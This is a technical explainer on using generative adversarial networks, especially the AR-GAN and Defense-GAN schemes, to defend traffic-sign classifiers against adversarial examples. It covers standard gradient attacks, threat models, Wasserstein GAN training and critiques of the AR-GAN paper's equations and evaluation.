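# Generative adversarial networks as a defence for traffic-sign classifiers against adversarial examples

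## Traffic-sign classifiers, adversarial examples and GANs

A traffic-sign classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that identifies the type of road sign in a camera image. Small, deliberate changes to the image can make it give the wrong answer while a person still reads the sign correctly. One proposed defence uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to produce images resembling a given collection. The defender trains the GAN on ordinary sign images. The system then either replaces each incoming image with the GAN's closest imitation of it or rejects images that the GAN cannot imitate. Salek, Mamun and Chowdhury of Clemson University applied this defence to traffic signs in *AR-GAN* (2024), and say they were the first to do so. The main open question is whether the robustness they report would hold against an attacker who takes the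 GAN into account, and nobody appears to have published that test.

### How a vehicle reads a sign

Sign reading has two stages. A detector searches the camera frame and draws a box around each sign it finds. Software then crops the box, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to the classifier, which computes a score for each class of sign and returns the class with the highest score. The driving software acts on that class, for example by braking for a stop sign or capping the speed at 50.

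Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that sign recognition depends on camera images alone, so other sensors such as LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot make up for an error. A stored map can supply some of the same information, but it will not include very recent changes such as new roadworks.

A GAN defence like AR-GAN works on the cropped image, between the detector and the classifier, so it cannot help if the detector misses the sign. Pavlitska and colleagues describe attacks on stop signs that aim to prevent detection.

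Most of the experiments use one or both of two public collections of sign images. The larger is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They extracted its 51,840 images, in 43 classes, from about ten hours of daytime video filmed on German roads in 2010. The images show a little over 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each taken as the car drove past, and the smallest are only 15 pixels on a side. The compilers dropped every class with fewer than nine usable signs, so rare signs are missing. They also kept all the images of one physical sign in the same subset, so the 12,630 test images show signs that do not appear in the training data. Convolutional networks, the usual type of neural network for images, did better on that test set than the human participants.

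Each GTSRB image contains one sign with a narrow margin around it, so the benchmark measures only classification. *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, from the Institut für Neuroinformatik, tests detection on 900 road scenes, each containing zero to six signs.

LISA, the American collection, covers 47 types of US sign, with 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames, according to UC San Diego's distribution page, *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*. Salek and colleagues give the same counts of annotations and frames but 49 sign types. The distributor's figure is probably safer, and Pavlitska and colleagues also give 47. The signs range from 6 × 6 to 167 × 168 pixels, and some frames are in grayscale. LISA is small for training a GAN. Salek and colleagues found too few images of most sign types, so they kept only stop signs and speed-limit signs and merged all the speed limits into one class.

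### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, usually while a person still reads it correctly. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, write this as a condition on two classifiers, the machine *f*₁ and a human annotator *f*₂. For an original image *x* and an altered image *x*\*,

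*f*₁(*x*) ≠ *f*₁(*x*\*) and *f*₂(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*\*),

and the two images must also lie within a set distance of each other as the human perceives them. Nobody can compute that last distance, so researchers put a limit on the pixels instead. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, written δ. The largest perturbation the attacker may use is the perturbation budget, ε, which only means something together with a norm, that is, a way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. (An attacker with a printer can also put a sticker on the sign, which is a different kind of limit: a small area, but any contents.)

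Random noise of the permitted size rarely fools a good classifier. An attacker needs to know which pixels to brighten and which to darken, and can calculate this from the gradient of the loss function, which is also used to train the network. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change, and each slope shows how fast the loss would rise if that quantity increased a little. Training keeps the image fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, brightening those with a positive slope and darkening those with a negative one.

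A linear classifier shows why this can work with changes too small to notice. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the size AR-GAN uses, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (three colour values per pixel). Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies a positive total as "stop" and a negative one as "speed limit". Suppose also that a certain stop sign scores +0.50.

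Now let the attacker change each number by at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Where the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the number by 0.02; where it is negative, the attacker raises it by 0.02. Each change takes 0.0002 off the score. That is nothing by itself, but there are 3,072 of them:

3,072 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.61, and 0.50 − 0.61 = −0.11.

The classifier now labels the sign "speed limit". If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01. The effect also depends on image size. At 16 × 16 pixels, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.15, and the classifier still labels the sign "stop".

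The general rule comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The score of an altered image splits into two parts,

*w*·(*x* + δ) = *w*·*x* + *w*·δ,

and the attacker controls the second. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, that part can reach ε*mn*. It grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one of them stays at ε. They tried it on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on altered ones, at ε = 0.25. That is a big change by the standards of photographs, though people have no trouble reading near-black-and-white digits through it. For one photograph and a much larger network, GoogLeNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer.

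GoogLeNet is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough near a given image for the same arithmetic to explain their failures. This explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that the line crossed many separate linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The example above is therefore best taken as an illustration of how tiny changes add up, and why deep networks fail remains an open question. An attacker doesn't need the answer, because a gradient gives the right direction for a small step whether or not the function is linear, and the attacker can compute a new gradient after each step.

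### Generative adversarial networks

The gradient is also what trains a GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design, which consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a short vector of random numbers, the latent vector *z*, and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training collection and not from the generator. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between these two networks. It has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

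Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. First the discriminator gets a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and its weights are adjusted so that it separates the two slightly better. Then the generator produces a new batch, and its weights are adjusted so that the discriminator classifies more of the batch as real. The generator never receives real images. It learns about stop signs only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how each generated image would have to change to pass as real. The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

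Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in theory, if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator is trained to its optimum at every step, the generated images come to follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator's best output is then ½ for every image. Real training falls short of this, partly because, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, each network's loss depends on the other's weights, which its own updates cannot change. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different latent vectors to nearly the same image and does not learn the variety of the training set. This makes synthesised images repetitive, but it is a more serious problem for a defence, because a generator that has not learned to produce signs at dusk or half hidden by a branch cannot reconstruct them.

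### Rebuilding the sign without the perturbation

A trained generator can produce many images, but they are only a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. The set of images it can produce is called its range. If the defender trained the generator only on unaltered signs, its range should include images that look like signs in different light and from different angles, but not signs overlaid with the faint pixel pattern of an attack, because the training data contained no such patterns.

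*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) turned this into a defence, and AR-GAN follows the same scheme. For each incoming image, the system searches for the latent vector that generates the closest image. It measures closeness by the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the two images. The next step depends on which of two uses the designer intends.

The first use is purification, which means altering or rebuilding an input to remove an adversarial perturbation before classification. One form of purification, called projection, replaces the camera image with the closest image in the generator's range and passes that to the classifier. A perturbed stop sign should come out as a plain stop sign.

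The other use is flagging, where the system treats an input as suspicious if it differs a lot from the closest image the generator can produce. Images that aren't flagged stay unchanged, so they lose no detail to an imperfect generator. But a flag doesn't identify the sign, so something else must then decide how to drive. The perturbation can also be too small to detect reliably. In the worked example, it adds up to a squared distance of only about 1.2. If the generator's error on ordinary signs is usually larger than that, the difference between the input and the generated image is a poor indicator of an attack.

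Both uses assume that unaltered signs lie close to the generator's range, and that adversarial examples lie further away, in such a direction that the nearest image in the range still shows the right sign. The first part has some theoretical support, as Samangouei and colleagues note that under ideal training conditions the average distance from real images to the range shrinks towards zero. The second part lacks such support, and they hypothesise that projection reduces adversarial noise on the grounds that the noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

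How plausible this is depends on what causes adversarial examples, which is disputed. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the main accounts. The oldest is that adversarial examples lie in small regions of very improbable images, which a generator that has learned what is probable should leave out. Another is that they exploit features that help predict the class in ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. This account supports the defence less, because unaltered signs also contain such features. A generator trained on those signs might learn to reproduce the features, and an attacker's version of them could then pass through the reconstruction.

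Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, describe attacks that do not perturb an existing picture. Instead, the attacker searches the latent space of a generative model for an image that a person would put in one class and the classifier puts in another. They warn that such images may defeat a GAN defence. In the extreme case, where the attacker has the defender's own generator, the image is already in the generator's range, so its reconstruction error can be zero and a perfect projection passes it to the classifier unchanged. It would take an attack on the generator and the classifier together to find out whether such images exist for a given sign classifier, and whether an attacker can turn a real photograph into something the generator rebuilds as the wrong sign.

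## Stating which attacks the defence must withstand

Anyone who builds or judges a GAN defence should first write down what the attacker can do, because a defence can do well against one attacker and fail against another. Defensive distillation, an early way of hardening image classifiers, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then designed three stronger attacks against networks with that defence and found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

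A threat model is a written description of the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness either can't be refuted or can be refuted by anyone who changes the image enough. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit may be useful research but doesn't refute the claim. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that readers can't rank defences by comparing success rates from different threat models.

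### Four ways to compute a perturbation

Salek and colleagues tested AR-GAN against four attacks, all of which use the classifier's gradients.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the attack from the worked example in the previous section, applied to a neural network. The attacker computes one gradient and takes a single step of the full budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, θ the classifier's weights and *J* the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. On a linear classifier, no perturbation within the same L-infinity budget raises the loss more. On a deep network the slopes change along the way, so one long step can miss adversarial examples that several short steps would find. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Salek and colleagues ran it with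 ε = 0.1.

DeepFool looks for that smallest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, where the answer is exact. If the classifier's score is *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and the boundary between two classes lies where the score is zero, the shortest route to the boundary is

δ = −*f*(*x*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖²,

where ‖*w*‖ is the L2 norm of the weights, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. In the earlier example, with a score of +0.50 and 3,072 weights of ±0.01, this formula changes each number by about 0.016. The whole perturbation then has an L2 norm of 0.90, against 1.11 for the FGSM change of 0.02.

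A deep network has no such formula. DeepFool therefore treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the boundary of that linear version, and repeats this from the new image until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each boundary and steps towards the nearest. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation slightly, by 2% in the original experiments, so that the image lands past the boundary rather than on it. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's.

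DeepFool has no perturbation budget, which makes one of AR-GAN's settings hard to interpret. Salek and colleagues report a DeepFool "perturbation magnitude" of ε = 0.1. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the open-source library they used, in which DeepFool's ε is the overshoot, the extra length added to the perturbation at the end. The 0.1 may therefore mean "10% past the boundary". If so, it does not limit the perturbation's size, which depends on how far each image lies from the boundary.

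The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, but it treats the problem as a trade-off. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖ + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This *f* is not the classifier's score. It measures how far the attacker still is from the wrong answer: the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class the attacker wants. Once the wanted class is ahead, *f* stops falling, and the search can concentrate on shrinking δ. (A setting called κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin.)

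The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the classifier relative to keeping the changes small. On a network for handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1, and that with *c* above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They therefore searched for the smallest *c* that worked, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each, though 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result. Salek and colleagues allowed at most 10 iterations, which makes their attack much weaker than the original, although it still fooled the classifier behind some of the simpler defences they tested.

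Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard form:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))).

The attacker computes a fresh gradient at each step, moves every value by a small amount α, and then applies Π, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, Π cuts back any value that has moved by more than ε. For an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its norm is ε. (This projection has nothing to do with the generator: Π maps onto the set of images the attacker is allowed to use.)

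The attacker usually repeats PGD from several random starting points within the budget and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard test.

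The PGD formula printed in the AR-GAN paper has no Π. It adds a signed step of size ε to the perturbation at every iteration:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x* + δₜ, *y*)).

If the paper's description of PGD is taken literally, 100 iterations at ε = 0.1 could push every pixel value to pure black or full brightness. The optimisation problem printed above it is also incomplete. It minimises δ while keeping the pixels in range but doesn't require the classifier to be wrong, so the solution is δ = 0. The experiments probably didn't run this way, since the toolbox has its own PGD code, but anyone reproducing them should use the standard form.

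### What the attacker knows

All four formulas need the classifier's gradients, and so its weights. An attacker without the weights has to get gradients from somewhere else.

| What the attacker knows | How the attacker proceeds | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | Trains a substitute classifier, attacks it, and tries the result on the real one | Black-box |
| The classifier's design but not its weights | Trains a copy with the same design and attacks the copy | Grey-box |
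| The classifier's design and weights | Computes gradients on the classifier as if there were no defence | White-box, defence excluded |
| The classifier and the defence | Attacks the whole system | White-box, defence included |

Substitutes work because an adversarial example for one network often fools another. They also need little data. In the black-box tests of Defense-GAN, Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker 150 real images, plus synthetic ones that the attacker labelled by querying the target classifier. The same approach has worked on German traffic signs, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. An attacker could presumably query a car's classifier by buying the same model of car.

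Papers use "white-box" for both of the last two rows, which causes most of the confusion about GAN defences. Samangouei and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the details of the classifier and of any defence, as does *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Salek and colleagues define it as full knowledge of the classifier, and their attack formulas use no other model's parameters. An attack computed against the classifier alone is defence-unaware, however much the attacker knows about the classifier, while an adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including the GAN.

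Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The random starting points for AR-GAN's latent search could qualify if the system draws new ones for every image. The generator's weights would be a poor secret, since replacing them means training a new GAN and updating every car. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum for a believable threat model, in which the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the system.

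### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows that the targeted version of FGSM differs only slightly from the untargeted one. The untargeted version adds the signed gradient to move away from the correct class *y*, and the targeted version subtracts the signed gradient computed for the chosen class *t* to move towards *t*.

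A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, so a defence will look stronger against it. But untargeted results can hide how much an error matters on the road, because a 50 limit read as 60 counts the same as a stop sign read as a speed limit. The German benchmark has 43 classes, so each sign has 42 possible wrong answers, and Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting results for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. AR-GAN has only two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, since a stop sign can only be misread as a speed limit.

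### Converting between norms

An ε of 0.1 can describe a plainly visible perturbation or one too small for an ordinary image file to store. Each AR-GAN image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, which an ordinary image file stores in steps of 1/255.

An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a change of 25 steps (0.1 × 255 = 25.5) to every value at once. If the attacker uses all of it, the L2 norm of the perturbation is

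√(3,072 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × 55.4 ≈ 5.5.

An L2 budget of 0.1 is 55 times smaller than that. Spread evenly, it allows each value to change by

0.1 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0018,

or 0.46 of a step. If the attacker then saves the result as an ordinary image, rounding removes the perturbation completely. The attacker could concentrate the change instead, but the budget covers a one-step change to only about 650 of the 3,072 values, or a 25-step change to a single one. Carlini and Wagner rounded their adversarial examples before counting successes and remarked that earlier work had mostly ignored the problem. If the attacker alters the numbers in the computer's memory after the image has been scaled, there may be no rounding at all, so the threat model should say where the change takes place.

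Salek and colleagues describe the PGD attack in their AR-GAN tests as an L2 attack with ε = 0.1, whereas FGSM at ε = 0.1 is an L-infinity attack. On the linear classifier from the previous section, the L2 budget could lower the score by at most 0.055 and the L-infinity budget by 3.07. Yet they report that PGD did more damage than FGSM to all four of the simpler defences, which would be surprising if the budgets were as stated. Perhaps the PGD runs used an L-infinity budget, or the pixel values were on a different scale. Checking the released code should settle this, and until then it is safer not to treat the two values of ε as comparable.

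### Who could alter the image inside the car

All of these attacks require an attacker to change individual pixel values after the camera has taken the picture. In a car, the attacker would need to intercept the image between the camera and the classifier, compute a perturbation for it, and write the altered values back before the classifier processes the image. They would probably have to repeat this for successive frames as the car approaches the sign.

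Salek and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach sensitive configurations or algorithms in a connected vehicle without physical access. This is a reasonable argument for assuming the attacker can read the classifier's weights, but changing the camera image requires write access to the running system. Someone with that access could more easily replace the image of a stop sign with a stored photograph of a speed-limit sign, which a GAN defence would reconstruct faithfully, or overwrite the classifier's answer. Carlini and colleagues mention other options, such as flipping bits in the network's weights or causing errors in the data processing. The main advantage of a small perturbation would be that it is harder to notice if the car keeps its camera images and an investigator later looks at them. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to make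 self-driving cars misread signs.

Most research on attacking sign recognition has been more practical. Of the 19 attacks in Pavlitska and colleagues' overview, 15 were tried in the real world, mostly by altering the sign itself.

There are still good reasons to test small digital perturbations. These tests measure the worst case, which random testing can easily miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion images, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker, however, searches for failures directly. The limits on the perturbations are also exact, so different groups can run the same test. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a system which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though passing gives no such assurance. This is a judgement rather than a proven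 result, because a sticker, unlike a small digital perturbation, can't change every pixel.

### A threat statement to adapt

The template below is for a classifier with a GAN in front of it, and the parts in italics are examples to replace. It doesn't set a number of attack steps, because only slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the same point. The template reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly under the stated attack.

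The system classifies 32 × 32 colour images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, into 43 types of traffic sign, after a GAN reconstructs each image. The attacker tries to cause any misclassification and, in a separate test, to have a stop sign classified as a speed limit. The attacker changes the image after cropping and scaling but before reconstruction. Each value may change by at most 8/255 (L-infinity), which allows up to 1.74 in L2, and the result must be rounded to whole steps of 1/255. The attacker knows the design and weights of the classifier and the generator, the training data, and the reconstruction procedure, including its number of steps and restarts, but not the random starting points, which the system draws afresh for each image. The attacker uses PGD against the whole system and an attack that relies only on queries, adding steps and restarts until robust accuracy stops falling.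 The claim is a robust accuracy of at least 80% on all 12,630 GTSRB test images, where an image counts as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every attack. The claim does not cover stickers, signs that the detector misses, or attackers who can replace the whole image or change the vehicle's software.

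## Training the generator and the classifier

A generator that has learned only some kinds of sign will rebuild every other kind as one of those, or as a blur. The training images therefore limit what the defence can be used for. The threat statement above covers 43 classes of sign, whereas Salek and colleagues trained AR-GAN on two. They proceeded in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on unaltered sign images (Classifier 1).
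2. Train several GANs on the same images.
3. Rebuild the test images with each generator, and keep the generator whose rebuilt images Classifier 1 labels most accurately.
4. Rebuild the whole dataset with that generator.
5. If Classifier 1 does worse on the rebuilt images than on the originals, retrain it on the rebuilt ones (Classifier 2).

The finished system consists of the chosen generator, Classifier 2 and the latent search. No training step uses adversarial examples, so the training is not specific to one kind of attack.

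### What each step is for

Classifier 1 is a ResNet9, a small network with eight convolutional layers and one linear layer. Its main use during training is to evaluate the generators, because neither the discriminator's output nor the reconstruction error shows whether a rebuilt stop sign is still a stop sign. Training several GANs makes sense because one run can turn out much worse than another.

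Choosing a generator by accuracy alone can select a bad one. Suppose a generator has collapsed so badly that it can produce only two pictures, a clean stop sign and a clean speed-limit sign. The search would return whichever picture was closer to the input, and Classifier 1 would usually label it correctly, so this generator might be chosen. But its reconstruction errors would be large even on ordinary signs, so they would be useless for flagging attacks. A defender should therefore compare reconstruction errors as well.

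The retraining in step 5 lets the classifier adapt to the generator's blur and colour shifts. Samangouei and colleagues tested this for Defense-GAN by comparing classifiers trained on original images with classifiers trained on rebuilt ones. On unaltered images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, retraining raised accuracy from 83.7% to 91.5%. On handwritten digits, which are easier to rebuild, accuracy rose only from 97.1% to 98.6%. Retraining did not reliably help against attacks. The classifier trained on originals did better in five of eight black-box tests on the clothing images.

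Retraining the classifier also can't restore information the generator has lost. If the generator turns a 30 limit sign into an 80, the retraining set contains a picture of an 80 labelled "30" alongside real 80s labelled "80", and the classifier has no way to get both right.

### Choosing the generator on the test images

Salek and colleagues split their images at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between models, so that they can test the chosen model on images that played no part in the choice. Salek and colleagues instead used the test set to choose the generator and to set the length of the latent search.

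Choosing the generator by its test-set score can inflate the reported accuracy, because the best of several scores is partly luck. The test set contains about 312 images. If a system's true accuracy is 95%, its score on 312 random images will typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points. If ten generators all had that true accuracy and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 97% on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, since most of the generators will fail on the same difficult images. Salek and colleagues don't say how many GANs they trained, so readers can't calculate the bias exactly. The validation set has the same number of images, so they could have used it to choose the generator with no disadvantage.

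The random split may be a bigger problem because LISA's images come from video, where neighbouring frames can show the same physical sign. Shuffling them can put nearly identical pictures in the training and test sets, and a generator can more easily rebuild a sign it was trained on. The German benchmark avoids this by keeping all images of one sign in the same set, but Salek and colleagues describe only a random shuffle. Step 4 has a similar ambiguity, because rebuilding "the whole dataset" includes the test images. Anyone repeating the procedure should retrain the classifier only on the rebuilt training images.

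### From the original loss to the gradient penalty

In the original GAN, both networks train on the same quantity:

*V* = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

E is the average over real images *x* in the first term and over random latent vectors *z* in the second. *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's output for a real image, and *D*(*G*(*z*)) is its output for a generated one. The discriminator's updates raise *V* and the generator's updates lower it. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, *V* is −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives every image ½, *V* falls to −1.39.

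The generator learns little when the discriminator is far ahead, as it usually is early in training. The discriminator calculates a raw score and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. The slope of the second term, log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), with respect to the raw score is −*D*(*G*(*z*)). If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001, the slope is only −0.001, so the least convincing images produce almost no correction. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which has a slope of 1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)), or 0.999 for the same image.

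In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) traced the difficulty to what the loss measures. With an ideal discriminator, the original loss amounts to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In their example, the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line at distance θ. The divergence is log 2 whether θ is 10 or 0.01, and it falls to zero only when the lines coincide, so its gradient can't guide the generated line towards the real one. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. For these two lines it equals θ, so it shrinks as they get closer.

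That distance is too hard to calculate directly for images, but a network can estimate it by maximising

E[*D*(*x*)] − E[*D*(*G*(*z*))].

This *D*, called a critic, returns a score that can be any number rather than a probability. The generator's updates lower the same quantity by raising the scores of generated images. The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its scores for two images may not differ by more than the L2 distance between the images. Without this limit, the critic could double the gap between the scores of real and generated images just by doubling the weights in its last layer.

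Arjovsky and colleagues enforced a version of the limit by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method they themselves called "clearly terrible". Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions, and that gradients could grow or shrink exponentially on their way through the layers. They replaced clipping with a penalty. The critic now *minimises*

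*L* = E[*D*(*G*(*z*))] − E[*D*(*x*)] + λ · E[(‖∇*D*(*x̂*)‖ − 1)²].

The first two terms are the Wasserstein estimate with its sign reversed. The third is the gradient penalty. Here *x̂* is a random blend of a real and a generated image,

*x̂* = *t* · *x* + (1 − *t*) · *G*(*z*), with *t* drawn at random between 0 and 1,

and ∇*D*(*x̂*) is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the blend's pixel values. A smooth function obeys the limit exactly when this gradient has an L2 norm of at most 1 everywhere. The penalty pushes the norm towards 1 from both sides, because an ideal critic has a norm of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated images. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 10, which AR-GAN also uses, a norm of 1.1 adds 0.1 to the loss and a norm of 2 adds 10. Gulrajani and colleagues chose 10 because it worked across many networks and datasets. Their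 procedure updates the critic five times for each update of the generator.

The equations in the AR-GAN paper differ from these. The paper includes logarithms in the Wasserstein loss, although a critic's score can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. Samangouei and colleagues print the loss without logarithms, as Arjovsky's group does. The AR-GAN paper also adds the penalty to a quantity that the critic *maximises*, which would reward the critic for breaking the limit. In its formula for the blend, the generator's input is an image, *G*(*x*), when it should be a latent vector. These errors are probably only in the printed equations, since training on the printed loss would be unlikely to work at all.

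Batch normalisation is another possible source of error when rebuilding AR-GAN. This common technique rescales a network's internal values using the whole batch of images, so each image's score depends on the others in the batch. The gradient penalty applies to each image separately, so Gulrajani and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the critic. Salek and colleagues mention the removal, yet they describe their discriminator as the one from the original Wasserstein GAN, which used batch normalisation. Their generator follows DCGAN, a standard convolutional design that enlarges the latent vector into an image layer by layer.

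Both Defense-GAN and the defence by Salek and colleagues use a gradient penalty in training. Salek and colleagues present the penalty as an advantage over Defense-GAN, which they describe as suffering from weight clipping, but Samangouei and colleagues state that they trained Defense-GAN with Gulrajani's procedure, which includes the penalty.

### How much the penalty helps

The penalty makes training more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on 32 × 32 photographs, once with the standard loss and once with their penalised loss. A run succeeded if its images passed a threshold on the Inception score, which rates generated images by how recognisable and varied they are. At a threshold of 5, 42 designs succeeded with both losses, 147 with only the penalised loss, none with only the standard loss, and 11 with neither. However, they found that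 image quality for the same design was only comparable to that of a standard GAN.

Salek and colleagues also write that the loss overcomes mode collapse. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that collapse is impossible if the critic reaches its optimum before each generator update, but five critic updates don't guarantee that it will. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) adds that the penalty acts only at the sampled blends and leaves much of the image space unchecked. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends replacing the two-sided penalty with one that applies only to norms above 1, which made training less sensitive to λ. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided form slightly better in early trials but had not studied the question fully.

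### Two classes of sign

AR-GAN's dataset contains 1,562 images of 32 × 32 pixels, of which 805 show stop signs and 757 show speed-limit signs with limits from 15 to 65 mph. Salek and colleagues merged all the speed limits into one class so that the two classes were similar in size, but the split left only about 940 images for training.

American stop signs are red octagons and speed-limit signs are white rectangles, so colour alone would separate most of them. The system could still tell them apart even if the generator blurred every digit. A classifier that always answered "stop" would score 51.5%.

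A car also needs the number, which is much harder to preserve. On German signs, a 30 and an 80 have the same red ring and white centre and differ only in part of one digit. Suppose that difference covers 12 pixels, each changing by 0.5 in all three colours. The squared distance between the two signs is then

12 × 3 × 0.5² = 9.

Now suppose the generator can produce the right number only with the whole image 0.06 too dark or too bright. That adds

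3,072 × 0.06² ≈ 11.

If a speed-limit sign reading 80 in the right light had a pixel error of 9, and one reading 30 in slightly wrong light had an error of 11, the search would choose the 80. These figures are invented, but the search does weigh every pixel equally, and the digits occupy few of them, so a small difference in lighting can outweigh a wrong digit.

The other gap is in the data for rare signs. The German benchmark has far more data than LISA, but it is spread unevenly across classes. *BAGAN* (Mariani, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) reports between 210 and 2,250 training images per class. At about 30 images per physical sign, a class of 210 images shows only about seven signs. A generator could easily learn the scratches and backgrounds of those seven and still reconstruct an eighth badly.

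### How training fails on signs

Mariani and colleagues trained GANs on all 43 classes of German traffic signs, at 64 × 64 pixels, to produce extra images of rare signs. They compared their model with ACGAN, a GAN that generates images of a requested class. ACGAN generated common signs well, but it collapsed to a single image for each of the three rarest classes. In one case, it generated a speed-limit sign when they requested a warning sign.

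They explain this by how ACGAN rewards its generator, which must draw images that look real and belong to the requested class. Real images of a rare class seldom appear in training, so most images of that class that the discriminator sees are generated, and it learns to reject the whole class as fake. The generator can then do better by drawing a convincing example of a common sign, even if it is the wrong one.

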